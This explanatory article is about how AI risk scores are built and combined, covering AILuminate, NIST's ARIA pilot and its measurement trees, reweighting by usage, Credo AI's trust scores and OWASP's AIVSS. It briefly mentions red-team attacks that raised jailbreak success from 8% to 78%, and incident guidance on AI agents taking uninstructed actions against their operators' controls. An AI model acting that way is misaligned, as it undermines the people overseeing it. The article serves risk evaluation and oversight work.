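# AI risk scores: combining benchmark results and deployment context for decisions

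## What is an AI risk score, and what evidence is it built from?

An AI risk score is a number or grade meant to indicate how much risk an AI system poses. It combines several pieces of evidence. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts that testers run and mark the same way on many systems. Some scores also account for the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, for what, with which tools, permissions and safeguards, and whom it affects. Companies, public bodies and regulators use these scores when they have to make a decision about a system and cannot read every test behind the score.

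Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots to answer patients' questions between appointments. One has the safety grade "Very Good" and the other has "Good". Whether the first is the better choice depends on what the grade measures. It could be how often the chatbot gave unsafe responses in a test, how it compares with its rivals, how bad its worst known flaw is, or how many patients it would hurt in a year.

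AILuminate, a benchmark run by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, uses grades with these names. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists purchasers among the people the benchmark should inform, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a single top grade for non-technical users who must decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. The benchmark covers medical advice, but raters accept such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and are instructed in their guidelines to ignore whether it is accurate. A chatbot could therefore recommend the wrong dose of a blood thinner, add that the patient should consult a doctor, and pass. Ghosh and colleagues state that inaccurate medical advice is out of scope, and MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes the benchmark as a test for general-purpose, low-risk chat applications. A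 hospital's patient line does not fit that description, so the grade may be correct and still have little bearing on what worries the hospital most.

### Risk, and four things that go by the name of a risk score

In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that it is now revising, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs (likelihood) and the magnitude of its consequences (severity). Estimating risk requires both, since a common nuisance and a rare disaster can carry the same risk.

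Ghosh and colleagues define risk similarly and distinguish it from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. They did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. By its makers' definitions, AILuminate therefore measures hazardous output. It produces a *grade of observed behaviour*. Testers calculate the share of responses that break the rules and convert it into one of five labels, most of them relative to a reference system.

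A *composite index* combines measurements of different things. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) draws on 19 benchmarks in four categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Each model gets a number and one of fifteen grades from F- to A+. Such an index covers far more than a single test, but its score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a score of 67 measures. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users, 20 said they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only 10 said they understood what the score does *not* represent. The survey used a small convenience sample and relied on users' assessments of their own understanding, so the number who actually understood may be lower.

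Some indices grade companies rather than products. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades Anthropic highest, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. If both of the hospital's candidates ran on models from one company, that index would not help the hospital choose between them.

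A *severity rating* describes how serious a single flaw is. Security teams have long rated software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) holds up as an example for AI testers. The rating helps a team decide what to fix, but it does not measure how many flaws a product has or how often people will encounter them.

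Only an *estimate of expected harm* tries to cover the whole of NIST's definition. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of events that could start a harmful sequence by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the size of the resulting harm. The result is in a familiar unit, such as dollars of damage a year. They contrast this with the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do, and argue that capability is only a source of risk. Their method needs many inputs that nobody has measured well.

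Many of these scores are presented as words or letters on an ordinal scale, where the values have an order but no stated distances between them. "Very Good" is better than "Good", but the scale doesn't define how much better, or whether that gap equals the one between "Good" and "Fair". Averaging such labels requires someone to choose the distances. Yu and colleagues did this openly in a small benchmark on adolescent mental health, where they had experts convert the levels of a clinical scale from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The step from 2 to 3 therefore counts six times as much as the step from 0 to 1. Equal steps would have produced different totals. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

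### The evidence underneath

Benchmark results are the easiest evidence to compare because every system gets the same prompts. AILuminate's official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories. Using a fixed set of prompts also has drawbacks. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, note that benchmark datasets are typically static and test a model in isolation, and that the questions may have been in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks in their review cover only risks their designers defined in advance, and 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response. Tests of single exchanges leave out cases such as a patient who writes five times in one night, more frightened each time.

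Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and gives some idea of the effort it takes, but it does not show how often ordinary users would encounter the failure. Results under attack can differ sharply from benchmark results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but every model tested did worse against adversarial prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Results like these matter more to the hospital if its chatbot can open patient records, since somebody may then have a reason to attack it.

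In field tests, ordinary people use the system in a realistic setting. These tests can show things that no set of prompts can, such as whether users believe an answer and intend to act on it. In its ARIA pilot, NIST asked testers whether they would cook the meal that a chatbot had recommended. Field tests and scripted prompts can also produce different scores. In example results from the pilot (NIST, 2025), which used a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 on scripted prompts and 2.80 in field tests, while an application for discussing television series scored 2.29 on scripted prompts and 4.29 in field tests. Field tests are slow, though, and poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 300 conversations has about a 3% chance of including it.

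Usage records show what people ask a chatbot, but not what happens after the conversation ends. Yu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to weight the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, and requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common in the records. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 per 100,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which is inconsistent with the two rates it reports.)

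Incident reports are the only evidence here that begins with harm in actual use. Schwartz and colleagues say that they typically lack detail about how a risk materialised and for whom. They also rarely include a count of the uses that went well. Practice is still unsettled. US agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it separates incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls from near-misses. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has yet to examine how monitoring and logging should change to support investigations. If a system has no reported incidents, that may only mean that nobody was recording them.

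Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Murray and colleagues rely on it because data on harm that AI has caused are scarce, and they ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how experts, or in some cases language models used in their place, connect benchmark results to the separate probabilities in a model of cyberattacks.

One result on how far experts agree is not very encouraging. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading people who make deployment decisions. Five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark against a list of 196 precautions, and all five agreed on 117. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each precaution was a yes-or-no question about a documented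 benchmark, which ought to be easier to judge than the probability of a harm that has never happened.

### Why a failure rate is not yet a risk

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure. Some benchmark papers call that share a probability of unsafe behaviour. But it is a frequency within a test set, whose builders decided how many dangerous prompts to include.

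Schwartz and colleagues describe a system's output as the first step in a chain. Someone has to be exposed to the output, make sense of it and act on it, and the action has to have an effect. Yu and colleagues work through a financial version of the chain, the yearly cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized platform running the model GPT-4 Turbo:

yearly cost = failure rate × share of relevant queries × share of failures that lead to a claim × queries a year × loss per claim

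With their estimates, the result is 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591, or about $14,000. Only the first factor, the failure rate, comes from a benchmark. They estimate that the cost would be a hundred to a thousand times higher at the same failure rate on a platform with a million users a day, or with damages near the top of the plausible range. They offer this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and the 0.002 in particular is a rough proxy, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on factors the benchmark doesn't measure.

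Their mental-health benchmark includes a comparison closer to the hospital's problem. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave responses below the "Good" threshold 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm among US teenagers was still about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because Yu and colleagues assumed that it reaches 59% of the relevant users and the Anthropic model 3%. Counting total burden makes sense for a regulator but not for the hospital, because the same patients would use whichever chatbot it bought. Dividing each burden by the number of conversations reverses the order, making the Anthropic model about one and a half times as bad. A regulator and a hospital could therefore reasonably rank the two models in opposite ways using the same evidence, though these estimates are illustrative, rest on assumed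 usage, and are not a basis for choosing a product.

A failure rate also leaves out safeguards, or includes them to an unknown extent. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has treated it, a definition that NIST takes from the standards body ISO. If a nurse reads every draft before it goes out, the hospital's residual risk may be well below what the chatbot's error rate suggests, but it may not be if the nurse approves two hundred drafts an hour. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want evidence that controls work in practice. A test result may already reflect some safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues tested some systems through the providers' own interfaces, where developers can add filters that a buyer who installs the model alone would lack.

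Yu and colleagues suggest treating failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin. This is a reasonable caution about failures the test didn't look for, but it seems doubtful as a general rule. The frequency of harm can be far below the failure rate when exposure is rare or a safeguard works well, as their own calculations for self-harm show.

### Who decides, and what they decide

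Four decisions come up often: whether to buy, release, restrict or repair a system. The hospital's purchasing committee is deciding what to buy, so it needs to compare the available products in the hospital's own setting, with its staff as part of the safeguards.

The developer decides whether to release a system, and comparing it with others helps less with that decision, because even the best of several systems may be too dangerous. According to National Law Review's summary, the October 2026 guidance advises organisations to start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only once their leadership is satisfied with a structured risk assessment.

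Both regulators and the organisation that deploys a system can restrict it. The hospital, for instance, can limit its chatbot to questions about appointments. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but Emmerson and colleagues note that it does not specify which technical evaluations count as meaningful evidence.

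The vendor's engineers and the deployer's technical staff are responsible for repairing AI faults, and executives decide how much to spend on repairs. A draft that NIST announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends describing technology risks to executives in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that they can weigh an AI fault against other spending.

These people do not see the same risks. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their use brings risks the developer never considered. Under its framework, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to law and the norms of its sector. The hospital therefore has to decide how many wrong answers, and of what kind, it would tolerate from either chatbot.

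## How are many test results combined into one number?

The hospital's committee may have several kinds of results on each chatbot, such as a failure rate from a benchmark, a log of nurses' attempts to trick it, and questionnaires from patients who tried it for a week. The committee can't add these up directly. Somebody has to decide what the combined score should measure, which results are relevant, how to put them on one scale, how much each should count, and which function turns them into one number. Every composite score depends on these decisions, and the people who create it may make some of them without noticing.

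The ARIA pilot is a good example because NIST published its scores at every level, down to single questions, so anyone can repeat the calculations. The pilot's meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts and 2.80 in field tests.

### Choosing what to measure and assigning data to it

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* shows four dimensions on which an application could be risky: validity and reliability, safety, accessibility and inclusiveness, and fairness, with harmful bias managed. The pilot covered only the first. NIST defines validity there as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements for its intended use, so a low-risk score means roughly that the application did its job. Someone who sees "risk: 6.30 out of 10" beside a meal planner may well mistake it for the chance of being poisoned.

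The next step, which NIST calls the crosswalk, is to decide which questions count as evidence for the chosen concept. In the pilot, NIST staff did this after testing had finished, so they had to build a validity score from answers they already had. For later rounds, they plan to do the crosswalk while writing the questions. The order matters because a question written for another purpose may fit the concept only loosely.

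Assigning data also means deciding how to treat unclear answers. The pilot's annotators, who read and labelled transcripts of the conversations, had to judge whether an application had violated a guardrail, meaning a rule about what it may and may not tell the user. In 964 annotations, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The other 223 have no answer because the annotator's response to an earlier question meant this question didn't apply. Violations make up 19% of all annotations, or 29% of those with a clear yes or no. NIST also lists a calibrated set with 49 violations in 267 decisions (18%). The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference.

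Under NIST's definition, an application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Giving a recipe with peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and refusing to give a harmless recipe both count as violations.

### One scale, one direction

The answers came in incompatible forms. Field testers rated helpfulness from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). They also rated, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), how strongly they agreed that the application had given them information that conflicted with their diet. Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had succeeded, a number with no fixed upper limit.

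Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, a paper that presents three of the pilot's results and the method behind them, converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means riskier. Many of the published questionnaire scores fit a straight-line conversion:

risk = 10 × (7 − rating) / 6, for a seven-point rating where 7 is best

risk = 10 × (agreement − 1) / 3, for four-point agreement with a statement that something went wrong

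A helpfulness rating of 6 then becomes 1.67. A field tester who chose "Disagree" when asked whether the meal planner had ignored their diet contributes 3.33, a third of the maximum risk, because only "Strongly disagree" counts as zero. That seems high for someone who reported no problem. The conversion assumes equal distances between the answers, although they form an ordinal scale. Greenberg and colleagues say they want to treat direction and scaling more consistently.

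### Weights and aggregation rules

Designers can give each result an explicit weight. The pilot's designers used plain means, medians and a maximum, and NIST says it plans to explore weighting in future. Even without explicit weights, results don't all count equally, because how much each one counts depends partly on how many others are in its group.

The aggregation rule determines what happens when results disagree. With a mean, a good result on one measure offsets a bad one on another. With a maximum, on a scale where high is bad, the worst result becomes the total. A median is the middle value, however far away the others are. If the hospital's chatbot scores 1, 2 and 9 on three tests, the mean is 4, the maximum is 9 and the median is 2. Each is a correct summary, but the committee would probably react to them quite differently.

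### Measurement trees

Greenberg and colleagues propose the measurement tree, a structure that keeps all these decisions visible. Its leaves are the data. Every other node stands for a concept the designers want to measure, such as "user perception", and has its own function for summarising the nodes directly below it.

Their formal definition has two parts. Let X be the set of data points. The first part is a hierarchical clustering H, a family of groups of data points that includes X itself and every single data point. Any two groups in H are either nested, one inside the other, or have nothing in common. The second part, written 𝔉, assigns a summary function to each group with more than one member and the observed value to each single data point. The tree is the pair

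M = (H, 𝔉)

and its values follow from the bottom up. Writing v for the value at a node:

v(leaf) = the observed value

v(node) = F(v(child 1), …, v(child k)), where F is that node's summary function

The functions can differ from node to node, and their output could be a category or a short text instead of a number. An ordinary accuracy figure is a two-level tree, with the right and wrong answers at the bottom and the percentage at the top. Greenberg and colleagues also redraw HELM, an established benchmark of language models, as a tree for the model Llama 2 (70B), which illustrates that familiar leaderboards already have this structure.

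Their small example has four data points with the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. One node summarises 1 and 3, another summarises 2 and 2, and the root, the single node at the top, summarises those two nodes. If every node uses the mean, both middle nodes have the value 2 and so does the root. If every node uses the maximum, the middle nodes have the values 3 and 2 and the root has the value 3.

Taking the mean gives a system that scored 1 and 3 the same values above the leaves as a system that scored 2 twice. The two trees are equal under the paper's definition, even though their data differ. If the scores rated the severity of medical mistakes, the hospital would want to know about the 3.

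Grouping can also change the result. The paper shows another tree that puts the 1 in its own group and the other three values together. Under the mean, the middle nodes become 1 and 2.33, and the root falls from 2 to 1.67 because the 1 now has half the weight instead of a quarter. (These new values are calculated from the paper's example and don't appear in the paper.) Under the maximum, the root is 3 with either grouping.

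A longer example in workshop slides from NIST mixes several rules. Three users answer one question with 2, 4 and 3 on a scale that ends at 4. The median is 3, which becomes 0.75. Their answers to another question are 0, 0 and 1, with a median of 0. The mean of these two item scores is 0.375, the value for user perception. Annotators' item scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.533, and averaging the users' and annotators' values gives 0.454 for field testing. A similar calculation gives 0.838 for red teaming. The node above them, for fairness and bias, takes the maximum, so its value is 0.838. (The annotators' raw ratings on the slide do not produce the item scores beside them, but the later steps are consistent.)

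In the slides, an "Overview" node sits above fairness and the other risk dimensions and summarizes them with a picture of all four values. NIST describes the planned output as "Not a single real-valued score". The score is meant to be the whole tree, which a reader can view to any depth. Each tree in the pilot still ends in a single number because the pilot scored only one dimension.

### How NIST ran the pilot

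*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), NIST's report on the pilot, describes seven applications from five organisations. Each application took part in one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, it had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that met a user's restrictions and preferences, and in Pathfinder it had to help plan a trip. NIST used these tasks as substitutes for more serious problems, with spoilers representing private or dangerous information, meal requests representing the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and travel advice representing falsehoods stated with confidence.

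Testing took place at three levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities. One engineer typically ran a fixed script for it. Red teamers were told to break the guardrails, for instance by getting a recipe with a prohibited ingredient. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet, exchanged as many messages as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

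The scores came from annotators, who labelled the conversations from all three levels, and from the red teamers and field testers, who answered questions about their own experience. No language model acted as a judge. NIST then combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a set of measurement trees meant to show how well an application maintains its performance across real settings and users' expectations.

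The paper and the report describe the same trees but give different totals for the annotated data. Greenberg and colleagues count 196 sessions, whereas NIST counts 508 dialogues. These units are equivalent, because each session pairs one tester with one application and has one dialogue. The paper's total probably covers only the sessions behind its three examples, while the report's covers the whole pilot. The examples are a proprietary model on travel planning, an open-source model on television, and a fine-tuned open-source model on meal planning.

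The levels of the tree also have different numbers. The paper places "validity and reliability" at level 1, and the report places it at level 2, with everything below shifted in the same way. The report's numbering probably leaves level 1 for the planned overview of all the risk dimensions. The scores themselves are identical. In the paper's numbering, which the rest of this account follows, the functions are:

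| Level | What the node summarises | Summary function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three testing levels | Maximum |
| 2 | Annotators' labels and users' perceptions | Mean |
| 3 | The separate questions | Mean, or median for some field-testing nodes |
| 4 | All the answers to one question | Mean, or median for some field-testing nodes |
| 5 | Single answers and labels | None (these are the data) |

### From single questions to 6.30

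For the meal planner, annotators judged the scripted conversations on five items. The scores were 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for responses that did not reflect the request, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. Their mean, 6.30, became the score for model testing because the engineer running the script did not fill in a questionnaire to average it with.

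In red teaming, annotators gave eight item scores, with a mean of 3.74. The red teamers' own answers gave two more scores, 1.89 for the number of successful attacks and 4.20 for irrelevant information, with a mean of 3.05. The average of these two means is 3.39.

The red teamers' two items and the annotators' eight items each make up half of the red-teaming score. Each red teamer item is therefore worth a quarter of the score, and each annotator item a sixteenth. As a result, a red teamer's opinion on whether the answers were relevant counts four times as much as the annotators' finding on guardrail violations. Unequal weights like these can arise without anyone intending them.

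In field testing, the annotators' seven items had a mean of 3.56. The users' five items scored 1.67 for unhelpful, 2.03 for inaccurate, 3.59 for incomplete, 1.67 for dissatisfying and 3.33 for unsafe (the question about conflicts with their diet). The summary of the users' items is their median, 2.03, rather than their mean. Averaging 3.56 and 2.03 gives 2.80.

The median can hide a serious problem that appears in only one item. Suppose every field tester had strongly agreed that the meal planner's suggestions conflicted with their dietary restrictions. The "unsafe" item would have risen from 3.33 to 10, but the median of the five items would still have been 2.03. The annotators might have noticed the conflicts, which would have raised their half of the score. A median sensibly protects against a few odd answers to the same question, but it is harder to defend across different questions,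 because the outlying item may be the one that matters.

The root takes the maximum of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80, so the meal planner's overall score is 6.30. Their mean would be 4.16 and their median 3.39. Averaging all 27 item scores without the branches would give 3.88. These three alternatives are this report's calculations, not results that NIST published. Greenberg and colleagues say that 6.30 suggests moderate risk, as does the television application's 4.29, but they call the travel planner's 2.88 low. Using the median would therefore put the meal planner between an application they call low-risk and one they call moderate.

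The television application shows that the method used to combine scores below the root can matter as much as the one used at the root. Its field testers' five item scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, with a median of 5.00. The zero was for the question of whether the application had revealed spoilers, the failure the scenario was designed to test. The application's root score of 4.29 came from field testing. Using the mean of the five items instead of the median would lower the field-testing score to 3.46. Red teaming would then be the highest branch, and the root score would drop to 3.55.

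### What the high score rests on

Taking the maximum makes sense because if a meal planner really fails people with allergies when they phrase a request in a certain way, other people's satisfaction does not make up for it. But the total then depends entirely on the highest-scoring branch, however little evidence that branch has, so a thousand more satisfied field testers would not have lowered the meal planner's 6.30.

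The evidence in this case was thin. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores in model testing come from small samples and pass straight up the tree. The script that NIST lists for the meal planner has eight prompts. The first seven are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests for versions that suit a vegetarian, a budget under $50, eight people, someone with nut allergies, a patient with coeliac disease, and someone who wants "the more raw, the better". Several begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of the application's previous answer. In the last prompt, the user is surprised that the ingredients don't include cheese and asks whether they should, which makes little sense if the recipe already included some.

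Field testers, by contrast, were fairly content, with a typical rating of 6 out of 7 for both helpfulness and satisfaction if the conversion above is right. That evidence is limited too, since Greenberg and colleagues had only 19 field testers across all three examples.

They offer three possible explanations for the gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted. The model may perform poorly on single, automated prompts. Or the prompts and the testing method may not reflect how people plan meals.

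The item scores help a little in choosing between these. Annotators judged five of the same items at all three testing levels, so it is possible to compare the conversations while leaving the users' opinions out:

| What annotators judged | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not operate as claimed | 9.00 | 3.15 | 1.88 |
| Request not reflected in the response | 7.00 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
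| Guardrail violation | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| User dissatisfaction | 5.95 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Mean of the five | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The author again calculated the means for red teaming and field testing in the last row. If users had simply overlooked faults, annotators should have found them in the field-test conversations, but on most items they found far fewer there than in the scripted ones. The exception is out-of-date information, which scored higher in field testing, so users may have missed some of those faults. For the other items, the difference seems to lie mainly in the conversations themselves, which favours the other two explanations. The comparison is not conclusive, because the samples are small and the same annotators may not have judged every level.

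Oddly, the application did worse with a fixed script than with people who were trying to break it. It may have received each prompt without the earlier ones. "Shouldn't that be included?" would then refer to nothing, and a score of 7.00 for not reflecting the request would be due more to the script than to the meal planner. But some prompts make sense alone, including the one about nut allergies, and a developer would need to read those transcripts before dismissing the result. The developer can't settle this from the root score, but can use it to decide which transcripts to read first.

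### Why NIST did not rank the applications

NIST states that comparisons between scores such as 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30 are not meaningful, because each score comes from a different application performing a different task. A travel planner that scores 2.88 might have done worse than the meal planner if someone had asked it for recipes.

Greenberg and colleagues add that the pilot's results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Without an error band, nobody can tell whether a difference of one or two points reflects the applications or the handful of conversations tested. They planned to explore several ways to estimate this uncertainty, including repeatedly resampling the data. Until such methods are in place, they consider measurement trees better suited to describing a model than to comparing it with others. Even with good error bands, one tree can be better than another at some nodes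 and worse at others, so there may be no overall ranking.

Taking the maximum at the root would cause another problem even if all three applications had done the same task. The travel planner's 2.88 comes from red teaming, the television application's 4.29 from field testing, and the meal planner's 6.30 from model testing. Ranking these scores would compare resistance to attack with users' experience and with performance on a script. That may be acceptable for finding out how bad the worst known result is, but it is a poor way to find out which application does its job best.

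Across the three trees, Greenberg and colleagues find that judgements were more favourable than unfavourable overall, and that unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and guardrail violations recur. The finding on superfluous content deserves some caution, because all three applications scored 4.69 on that item in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Only two annotators worked on that category in the whole pilot, making 65 annotations. The three applications, which used different models for different tasks, may really have been equally long-winded, or the item may hardly distinguish one application from another. If it hardly distinguishes them, it raises every field-testing score without helping anyone choose between the applications. Leaving it out would lower the meal planner's annotator score in field testing from 3.56 to 2.92.

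The pilot can still serve its intended purpose, since NIST states that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations themselves. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. A hospital could then build a tree around its patients' questions and decide whether a dangerous answer about blood thinners should count the same as an unhelpful answer about parking.

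## How does the way a system is used change its score?

A benchmark's builders choose its mix of prompts, but the mix a chatbot receives in use depends on where it is deployed. A hospital's patients send different requests from a phone company's customers, so the same chatbot may fail far more often in one place than in the other. If a benchmark reports a failure rate for each kind of request, anyone can recalculate the overall rate for a particular deployment's mix. Some schemes also apply context modifiers, which adjust a score for other facts about the deployment, such as whether the system can act without human approval.

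### Reweighting by use

Suppose chatbot A fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of medical ones, while chatbot B fails on 3% and 5%. The overall failure rate in any setting is

overall rate = (ordinary share × ordinary failure rate) + (medical share × medical failure rate)

| Setting | Medical share of requests | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split benchmark | 50% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
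| General helpdesk | 5% | 1.45% | 3.1% |
| Clinic | 80% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

B does better on the benchmark and in the clinic, but A does better at the helpdesk. Their failure rates are equal when medical requests make up two sevenths of the total, or about 29%. Below that share, A has the lower failure rate, so a buyer who knows the share is clearly lower doesn't need precise usage data.

The overall rate counts every failure equally, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong visiting hour. At the helpdesk, medical requests are 5% of traffic but account for about a third of A's failures. In the clinic, they account for nearly all of them. If medical failures do more harm than others, the two settings differ more in harm than in their overall rates, which are 1.45% at the helpdesk and 8.2% in the clinic.

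### Usage data and failure rates that carry over

A clinic that hasn't launched its chatbot has no records of how patients use it. It can look at phone logs or messages to its staff, run a small trial, or test simulated deployment scenarios. These are imperfect guides because people may ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a receptionist. If medical requests were 60% of the total instead of 80%, A's failure rate would be 6.4%. Someone also has to decide which requests count as medical, since a question like "Can I take my tablets before the scan?" could easily be classed as being about appointments.

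The failure rates also have to carry over from the test to the clinic, which is harder to check. Reweighting corrects for the mix of categories but not for differences within a category. The benchmark's medical prompts might come from healthy adults asking about colds, while the clinic's patients have three conditions and take eight drugs. The clinic's version of the chatbot may also have its own instructions and filters, which could lower the rate. Finer categories let reweighting correct more of the mix, but they leave fewer test prompts in each. Dividing 1,000 medical prompts evenly among 50 topics leaves 20 per topic, so a 10% failure rate means two failures.

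Once the chatbot is running, field data can correct both inputs. The clinic can count how many requests are medical and ask clinicians to review a random sample of the conversations. Early on, the sample will be small, so it makes sense to combine it with the benchmark result:

estimated rate = (n₀ × benchmark rate + failures found) / (n₀ + conversations reviewed)

Here n₀ is the number of field conversations the clinic thinks the benchmark result is worth. This is the Bayesian estimate for a proportion. Suppose the clinic sets n₀ at 100, reviews 40 medical conversations and finds 8 failures. The raw field rate is 20%, and the estimate is 18/140, or 12.9%. After 400 conversations and 60 failures, the estimate is 70/500, or 14%, and the overall rate in the clinic becomes 11.4% instead of 8.2%. The choice of n₀ is a judgement, but it matters less as the clinic reviews more conversations.

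The clinic's sample has to be random, or the clinic has to know how it differs from a random one. Complaints are a poor substitute, because patients won't complain about a wrong answer they believed. At the helpdesk, where 5% of conversations are medical, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 medical ones. Reviewers there could deliberately sample more medical conversations, then give them a 5% weight in the overall result.

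### Weighting benchmarks by relevance

Most buyers have neither usage records nor benchmarks split by topic. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, offers Model Trust Scores for these buyers. The scheme first removes models that fail a buyer's fixed requirements, then scores the rest with benchmarks weighted by relevance to the intended use.

The requirements include which cloud services offer the model, whether the buyer can run it on its own machines, and what the licence permits. Of the 18 entries in Credo AI's table, 8 are models a buyer can host itself, and only IBM's Granite 3.0 has training data that Credo AI marks as clean, meaning public-domain or specifically licensed. A buyer who insists on clean data therefore has one candidate left before looking at any test results. Newer models have since replaced some of the entries, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, but the method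 doesn't depend on these entries.

Filtering first has a clear advantage over averaging everything together, because it stops a high score from offsetting a failed requirement. Credo AI notes that DeepSeek's terms for its own online service let the company train on customers' data. For a hospital with confidential records, no safety result would make up for that.

In the second stage, Credo AI compares models on capability, safety, cost and speed. For capability and safety, it gives more weight to the benchmarks it judges more relevant to a use. MedQA, a medical benchmark, counts towards the safety of a diagnostic support system because it includes a test for racial bias.

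A relevance weight is an opinion about how informative a test result is for the buyer, unlike the clinic's 80%, which is a frequency that someone can count in its traffic. The clinic also can't check the weighted score by counting failures, because the score isn't a failure rate.

Some of the opinions are questionable. Credo AI acknowledges that the FailSafeQA benchmark uses financial documents, but considers it highly relevant to predicting patients' risks because it tests whether answers stick to the information provided. That assumes a model that reads company accounts carefully will also read medical notes carefully. Credo AI gives a similar endorsement to MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, for at least 18 uses, from drug safety monitoring to property valuation. Honesty probably matters in all of them, but a benchmark with much the same weight everywhere does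 little to adapt the score to a particular use.

Credo AI describes tests designed for the buyer's own use, rather than these scores, as the gold standard, but says that most organisations lack the expertise to run them.

### AIVSS: severity plus the agent's abilities

Context modifiers come from a different tradition, the rating of security flaws. The software-security organisation OWASP has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that rates flaws in AI agents, systems that plan and take actions through tools. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

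AIVSS starts from the base score in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires an account or a user's participation. Other questions cover how badly the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of other systems connected to it. A calculator converts the answers into a number from 0 to 10, which measures only severity.

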